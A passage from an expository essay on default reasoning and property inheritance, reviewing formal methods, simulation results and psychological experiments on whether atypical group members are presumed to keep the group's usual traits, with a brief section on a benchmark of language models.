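| 0.5 | −0.060 | 0.089 | −0.222 |

The distance score for Z's additions falls as populations become more orderly, and it is negative at an entropy of 1. A stricter score, which deducts points for overestimates, is already negative at 1.5. Thorn and Schurz's earlier version of the study, *Ampliative Inference Under Varied Entropy Levels*, used separate runs and found nearly the same values, such as 0.234 at an entropy of 3.5 and −0.069 at 0.5. This shows that the averages are stable, but it is not an independent check because the same two researchers did both studies with the same method.

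Inheritance often fails in orderly populations because they have a few large kinds and many tiny ones. Z lets a subgroup inherit its group's traits on the assumption that the subgroup is not rare within the group. Thorn and Schurz explain that at an entropy of about 1, the subgroup and the rest of the group nearly always differ greatly in size, so about half of these inferences are wrong. A country made up almost entirely of tall blonds and short dark people is orderly in this sense, and so is one made up almost entirely of tall blonds and short blonds. In such countries, an expectation about short people's hair is either almost always right or almost always wrong.

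The betting score rises instead, because it weights each conclusion by how often it applies. When inheritance fails, the subgroup is usually rare, so most bets about it are called off and the mistake lowers the score only slightly. Thorn and Schurz therefore recommend Z's additional conclusions to people who need a basis for action, even in very orderly populations.

This defence is weaker in Jon's case because we already know that he is short, so the rarity of short Swedes no longer reduces the expected loss from betting that he is blond. The distance score is the better guide to his case because it ignores how common the subgroup is. How orderliness affects expectations about people like Jon is still untested, because the entropy studies did not include MinC, and QC's additions mix inheritance by exceptional subgroups with conclusions that contradict accepted rules.

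## What people and language models conclude about atypical members

In 1992 Lehmann and Magidor did not know whether people would expect a short Swede to be blond. Experimenters have since asked people similar questions, mostly using stories about drills, journals and ravens. The answers vary with the wording, but in the case closest to the Swede question, more people presumed that an atypical individual had its group's usual trait than withheld judgement.

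### Resembling a known exception

In 1989 Vladimir Lifschitz published 25 benchmark problems for default reasoning, with the answers that researchers in the field generally accepted. Any new formal system was supposed to match these answers. The researchers had relied on their own intuitions, so Elio and Pelletier tested whether other people would give the same answers in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems* (1993).

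The simplest problem concerns two heavy blocks, A and B. Heavy blocks are normally on the table, but A is not, and the task is to say where B is. The accepted answer is that B is on the table, because one exception to a rule is no reason to suspect another. By the same reasoning, knowing Nils, a dark-haired Swede, is no reason to doubt that other Swedes are blond.

Elio and Pelletier turned four such problems into everyday stories and gave them to 80 psychology students, who wrote their own answers and could say "can't tell". In one story, electric drills are normally in the utility cabinet, but the Craftsman drill is on the workbench, and the question is where the Black & Decker drill is. Across all the problems, 58.5 per cent of the answers followed the rule, 10 per cent placed the object with the known exception, and 17.6 per cent were "can't tell". The rest were other conclusions.

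The students followed the rule less often when the story listed features the two objects had in common. In stories that specified exactly where the exception was, the share following the rule fell from 60.5 to 45 per cent with these features listed, and the share expecting the second object to behave like the exception rose from 9 to 19.5 per cent.

Elio and Pelletier (1996), in *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions*, then asked which shared features matter. They used rules of the form "most x's have property P" and analysed the answers of 69 students, 23 in each of three conditions. In one story, medical journals are usually in the health sciences library, but *Cardiac News* is in a departmental reading room, and the students had to say where *Drug Developments* was likely to be. One group read nothing about what the journals had in common. Another read that both came out monthly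 in light-blue covers, which a separate group had judged irrelevant to a journal's location. The third read that both were expensive, that copies had gone missing, and that graduate students used them daily. These facts could explain why the university kept *Cardiac News* somewhere else.

| Features shared with the exception | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule | Other answer | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
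| None mentioned | 70% | 12% | 11% | 7% |
| Apparently irrelevant | 54% | 18% | 25% | 3% |
| Could explain the exception | 45% | 19% | 15% | 21% |

Elio and Pelletier propose that people try to explain why the known exception breaks the rule, then ask whether the explanation also covers the new case. This accounts for the last row better than the middle one. Elio and Pelletier could not explain why light-blue covers made so many students give some other answer, and suspect that the students found these features relevant after all.

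The formal methods that work only with rules about groups cannot use information about Nils unless someone turns it into a rule. The students' reasoning would use it. If Nils is short as well as dark, and we think his ancestry explains both traits, we have some reason to wonder whether the same explanation covers Jon. We have no such reason if Nils is dark because he dyes his hair. This reasoning resembles Delgrande's view that default conclusions should depend on relevance.

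### Two rules and two exceptions

Another of Lifschitz's problems has the same form as Jon's case. Heavy blocks are normally on the table and normally red. Block A is not on the table, and block B is not red. The accepted answer is that A is red and B is on the table. If Jon is a short Swede and Nils a dark-haired one, the corresponding answer is that Jon is blond and Nils is tall. Lexicographic closure gives both conclusions, and rational closure gives neither. So Lehmann and Magidor's 1992 advice went against an answer listed as generally accepted in the field three years earlier.

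In the 1993 experiment, half of the students said what they would conclude and the other half said what a robot should conclude. The table gives the share of answers that followed the rule and the share that were "can't tell".

| Problem | Rule, own view | Rule, for a robot | Can't tell, own view | Can't tell, for a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, one exception | 62.5% | 76.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% |
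| The same, plus an irrelevant fact | 60.0% | 58.7% | 13.7% | 22.5% |
| Two rules, each object breaks one | 43.7% | 52.5% | 15.0% | 27.5% |
| One rule, one possible exception | 61.2% | 73.7% | 17.5% | 11.2% |

The students followed the rules least often in the problem that resembles Jon's case. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people who find something atypical in one way may expect it to be atypical in others. That expectation would make someone hesitate about Jon.

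The figures only partly support this suggestion. When the students answered for themselves, 17.5 per cent of their answers matched the known exception, the same share as in the first problem, but "other" answers rose from 6.2 to 23.7 per cent. Some of these may have made the block atypical in a second way, for example by giving it a third colour, but Elio and Pelletier do not say how many did. "Can't tell", the answer that rational closure supports, was hardly more common than in the other problems. The problem also contains more facts, and some students may have lost track of one.

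Elio and Pelletier reused the same four problems in 1996. They chose the simplest statistical model that fit the answers well, and it did not distinguish between the problems. They had 69 answers to each problem instead of 160, so they could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the evidence that people treat cases like Jon's differently comes mainly from one experiment.

Elio and Pelletier also report an "Asimov effect", in which people think that robots should be more cautious than humans and should answer "can't tell" more often. The table shows this for the two middle problems. In the other two, the students wanted the robot to answer "can't tell" less often than they did themselves. In three of the four problems, they also wanted it to follow the rule more often than they did.

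People do not always expect even ordinary members of a class to have its usual traits. In a second study from 1996, 64 students read short articles about classes and subclasses, such as conifers that mostly have bitter sap and a subgroup that mostly has sweet sap. About 70 per cent thought another tree in the subgroup would have sweet sap. For man-made classes, such as musical instruments, the share who gave a new member its subgroup's usual trait was 69 per cent if the article gave no class sizes but only 41 to 47 per cent if it did. Elio and Pelletier think that people may regard man-made classes as more varied, and that seeing class sizes reminds them of this variety. On that account, whether people presume that Jon is blond would depend partly on how alike they think Swedes are.

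### Ravens in the jungle

Psychologists of language have studied this inference by asking whether people find a sentence less likely to be true when a modifier is added, as when "Swedes are blond" becomes "Short Swedes are blond". Connolly, Fodor and colleagues (2007) tested sentences of this kind in *Why stereotypes don’t even make good defaults* to find out whether people who combine two concepts, such as "jungle" and "raven", assume that jungle ravens have the typical traits of ravens.

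They asked 40 participants to rate 40 sentences, each in one of four versions, from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). Jönsson and Hampton (2012), in *The modifier effect in within-category induction*, repeated the experiment with the same sentences and 29 students in London. The table gives the average ratings. Those for the first experiment come from a re-analysis by Strößner (2021), in *Default Inheritance in Modified Statements*.

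| Version | Example | Connolly and colleagues | Jönsson and Hampton |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modifier | Ducks have webbed feet | 8.38 | 8.31 |
| Typical modifier | Quacking ducks have webbed feet | 7.72 | 7.51 |
| Atypical modifier | Baby ducks have webbed feet | 6.88 | 6.59 |
| Two atypical modifiers | Baby Peruvian ducks have webbed feet | 6.49 | 6.27 |

Any modifier lowered the ratings, and an atypical one lowered them further. A second atypical modifier made a smaller difference, which was not statistically significant in the London experiment.

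Connolly and colleagues took the drop as evidence that people do not simply carry typical traits over to a subgroup. But the ratings stayed well above the middle of the scale, so people do let subgroups inherit these traits, though with less confidence. The more likely people thought a trait was in the whole group, the more likely they tended to think it was in an unusual subgroup. The correlation between ratings of the unmodified sentences and ratings of those with an atypical modifier was 0.60 in Strößner's re-analysis and 0.41 in the London experiment.

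Connolly and colleagues used atypical modifiers that had no obvious connection to the trait and, unlike Jon's shortness, did not have to conflict with any familiar rule. Most ravens live outside jungles, so a jungle raven is unusual in the same way as a Swede born on a Tuesday. A short Swede also breaks a rule that the reasoner has explicitly accepted. The ratings therefore measure how far people trust a trait in a small or unfamiliar subgroup, and people may trust it less in a subgroup they already know to be an exception.

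### Why a modifier lowers the rating

There are three main explanations. People may doubt that the subgroup has the trait simply because they know little about it. They may know something that connects the modifier with the trait. Or they may assume that nobody would mention the modifier unless it mattered. This last idea comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners expect speakers to say only what is relevant.

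Knowledge clearly matters in some cases, even though Connolly and colleagues tried to exclude it. Strößner points out that adding "inexpensive" lowered the rating of "limousines are long" by 4 points, presumably because cheap cars tend to be short. "Pet hamsters live in cages" received a higher rating than "hamsters live in cages". But knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because Christina Gagné and Thomas Spalding found in 2011 that meaningless words, which people know nothing about, also lower the ratings.

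Jönsson and Hampton (2007, *On prototypes as defaults*) tested the other two explanations by showing people both versions of a sentence and asking which was more likely to be true, or whether they were equally likely. People chose "equally likely" in 69 per cent of the trials with a typical modifier, 61 per cent with an atypical one and 60 per cent with two atypical ones. Those who preferred the unmodified sentence then had to give a reason. Of the meaningful reasons, 77 per cent for the atypical modifiers and 97 per cent for the typical ones concerned either the oddness of mentioning the modifier or knowledge about the world. Many people added that both sentences were equally likely, but that it made more sense to state the general one. Jönsson and Hampton calculate that unexplained doubt about inheritance accounts for fewer than one case in ten.

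Typical modifiers are a useful test because they should barely change how likely a statement is. Nearly all ravens have feathers, so "feathered ravens are black" should be about as likely as "ravens are black", but people rate it lower. In 2017, Gagné and colleagues told people to assume that bottles are cold in certain ovens and asked what percentage of bottles are cold. The average answer was 96 per cent, but for "normal bottles" it was only 88 per cent. People had no good reason to doubt that a normal bottle has a trait bottles normally have, so the word "normal" must have suggested a contrast.

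People make the same judgement even when it is illogical. Jönsson and Hampton report that people thought "All strawberries have seeds" more likely to be true than "All Lithuanian strawberries have seeds", although the second follows from the first. They attribute this to people judging by similarity, since a Lithuanian strawberry seems less like the standard strawberry. Strößner notes that the difference was smaller when people saw the two sentences together.

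Gagné and Spalding favour an explanation closer to doubt, in which people expect any subcategory to be partly like its parent category and partly different. In 2015 they found that meaningless modifiers raise the ratings of unlikely traits, so that people rate "plary whales are small" as more likely than "whales are small". This fits their view, because someone who is unsure about a kind of whale should be less sure that it is large. It also fits the view that a modifier suggests a contrast.

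Strößner describes a 2020 study with Gerhard Schurz that supports a mixture of explanations. The drop was much smaller when people compared the two sentences directly, or when they read a story about particular animals, such as a Norwegian lamb called Norwy. Yet some drop remained even when people mostly denied that the modifier was relevant. Strößner and Schurz therefore attribute much of the effect to what the modifier suggests in conversation, in addition to what people infer from their knowledge.

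If we meet Jon at the station and see that he is short, nobody has chosen to tell us his height, so we have no reason to take it as a hint about his hair. In the written puzzle, Lehmann and Magidor do tell us his height. A reader may take this as a hint that his height bears on his hair, and so be more cautious about concluding that he is blond than they would be on meeting him.

Some loss of confidence is reasonable in any case. If a modifier picks out an arbitrary part of a group, as Jönsson and Hampton suppose, we should expect the same figure for that part as for the whole group, but trust it less the smaller the part is. In the earlier count of possible groups drawn from 1,000 Swedes, the share of blonds in a group of 200 typically differed from 80 per cent by 2.5 percentage points. For a group of 20, the typical difference is about 9 points. Jönsson and Hampton doubt that people actually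 reason this way. Connolly and colleagues had objected that carrying typical traits over to ever narrower groups invites "indefinitely many bad bets". Jönsson and Hampton answer that this assumes modifiers tend to count against group membership, which is not generally true.

### Inheritance by exceptional subgroups

Ratings of ravens can't distinguish rational closure from lexicographic closure, because both let ordinary subgroups inherit the group's traits. The two disagree about whether penguins inherit wings from birds, but people can answer that from memory. In *On Using Human Nonmonotonic Reasoning to Inform Artificial Systems*, Ford (2005) makes the same point about the question of whether Tweety flies.

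Benferhat, Bonnefon and Da Silva Neves (2005), in *An overview of possibilistic handling of default reasoning, with experimental studies*, tested thirteen patterns of inference for three properties: rational monotonicity, property inheritance, and leaving a question open when the rules about it conflict. They concluded that all three are psychologically relevant. Property inheritance is relevant to Jon's case. Lexicographic closure extends it to exceptional subgroups, while the minimum specificity method, which gives the same conclusions as rational closure, does not. People's answers were closer to those of lexicographic closure.

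It is less clear whether people withhold judgment when defaults conflict. In a pilot study by Elio and Pelletier, half of the participants drew a conclusion about people who are both Quakers and Republicans. Half of those participants expected such people to be pacifists, and the other half expected them to be hawks.

Ford describes experiments with invented plants and animals, so participants could not answer from memory. When no rule conflicted with an inherited trait, nearly everyone accepted it. Nineteen students were told that all zillos are small, that small plants are usually found in deserts and that Garffi is a zillo, and all of them concluded that Garffi was likely to be found in deserts. But when the rules conflicted as they do for Tweety, only 7 of 19 students in one study and 2 of 12 in another followed the rule about the narrower group, which theorists regard as the obvious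 answer.

Jon's case falls between these two. As with Garffi, no rule opposes the conclusion that he is blond, but one of the accepted rules fails for him. If people react mainly to conflict about the trait in question, they are likely to treat him like Garffi. If they react to any sign that an individual is unusual, they are likely to hesitate, as some of Elio and Pelletier's students may have done.

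### The three-legged dog

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 28 language models a question of the same form as the one about Jon: if dogs are hairy, dogs have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog, can we infer that Fido is hairy? They call this pattern Independence, and tested it alongside 19 others. For each pattern, they wrote 20 examples with familiar words and 20 with invented ones. The models had to answer yes or no.

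Kirkpatrick and Sterken count Independence among 15 "uncontroversial" patterns, with "yes" as the correct answer, so a model that followed Lehmann and Magidor's 1992 advice would be marked wrong. They acknowledge that people often resist such conclusions about individuals that are exceptions to another rule, and they leave open whether the expert answers are the right standard.

Their main accuracy figures combine the 15 patterns, so they are a weak guide to the Independence pattern. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, answered 96.5 per cent of the questions correctly. If the patterns count equally, each makes up about 6.7 per cent of the total, so a model could score 96.5 per cent and still get about half of the Independence questions wrong. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and their scores are no evidence about how current models would answer.

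### Whether people's answers set the standard

Elio and Pelletier ran their experiments to help settle which default inferences are correct, as well as to find out how people think. In *What Should Default Reasoning Be, by Default* (Pelletier and Elio 1997), they point out that researchers in artificial intelligence justify their theories by appeal to human skill at default reasoning but don't use data about it. They also defend the stronger claim, which Ford calls psychologism, that default reasoning has no standard of correctness apart from what people do, and that the correct answers are those that ordinary people, taken as a whole, give. Deductive logic does have such a standard, which is why we can say that most people get a particular problem wrong.

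Lehmann and Magidor had already rejected this, arguing that people are bad with statistical information. Ford adds three objections. First, people who reason badly in deduction are unlikely to reason well here. Second, some of their answers rest on mistakes, such as counting lines of argument that do not exist, or treating an argument as stronger because one of its steps contains the word "all". Third, jumping to a conclusion and later withdrawing it is not evidence of good reasoning, since a good system should reach the best available conclusion at once.

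Ford still considers the experiments useful. A minority of people gave consistent answers for sound reasons, and Ford found a way to identify them. One test question was whether it is possible that none of Jim's friends are Fred's friends, given that all of Jim's friends are Tom's friends and Tom's friends are usually Fred's friends. It is possible, just as it is possible that no short Swede is blond even though Swedes usually are. Only 4 of 17 undergraduates answered both this and a companion question correctly, compared with 7 of 10 postgraduates and academics. The people who answered both correctly were better at telling which of two conflicting arguments was stronger. Ford used their reasoning as the model for a formal system that draws conclusions at different levels of strength.

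This selection already assumes a standard that does not come from the majority. In *Rationality in human nonmonotonic inference*, Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste take a position between the two. They accept that one may judge human reasoning by a norm, but argue that classical logic and probability theory cover only a special case, because everyday reasoners have imperfect knowledge.

Letting the majority decide would not give a clear verdict on Jon's case. In the closest experiment, answers that followed the rule were far more common than "can't tell", but they made up more than half of the total only when people answered on behalf of a robot. The majority standard is hard to use because it gives different results for people and machines, and because it shifts when a story mentions light-blue covers.

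Pelletier and Elio's premise is also too strong for a case like this one. How many short Swedes are blond is a matter of fact, and one can score a policy by how well the expectations it produces match such facts, as Thorn and Schurz did in their simulations. If people generally expected short Swedes to be dark-haired but most were blond, their expectation would be wrong.

Human judgement has more authority over what the rules mean. Lehmann's prototypical and presumptive readings lead to different conclusions about Jon, and which one a speaker intends depends on how people use such sentences. Researchers can study that experimentally, but they would have to ask something other than whether Jon is blond. They could ask whether a speaker who called Swedes blond and tall has misled a listener who then wrongly presumed that a short Swede was blond.
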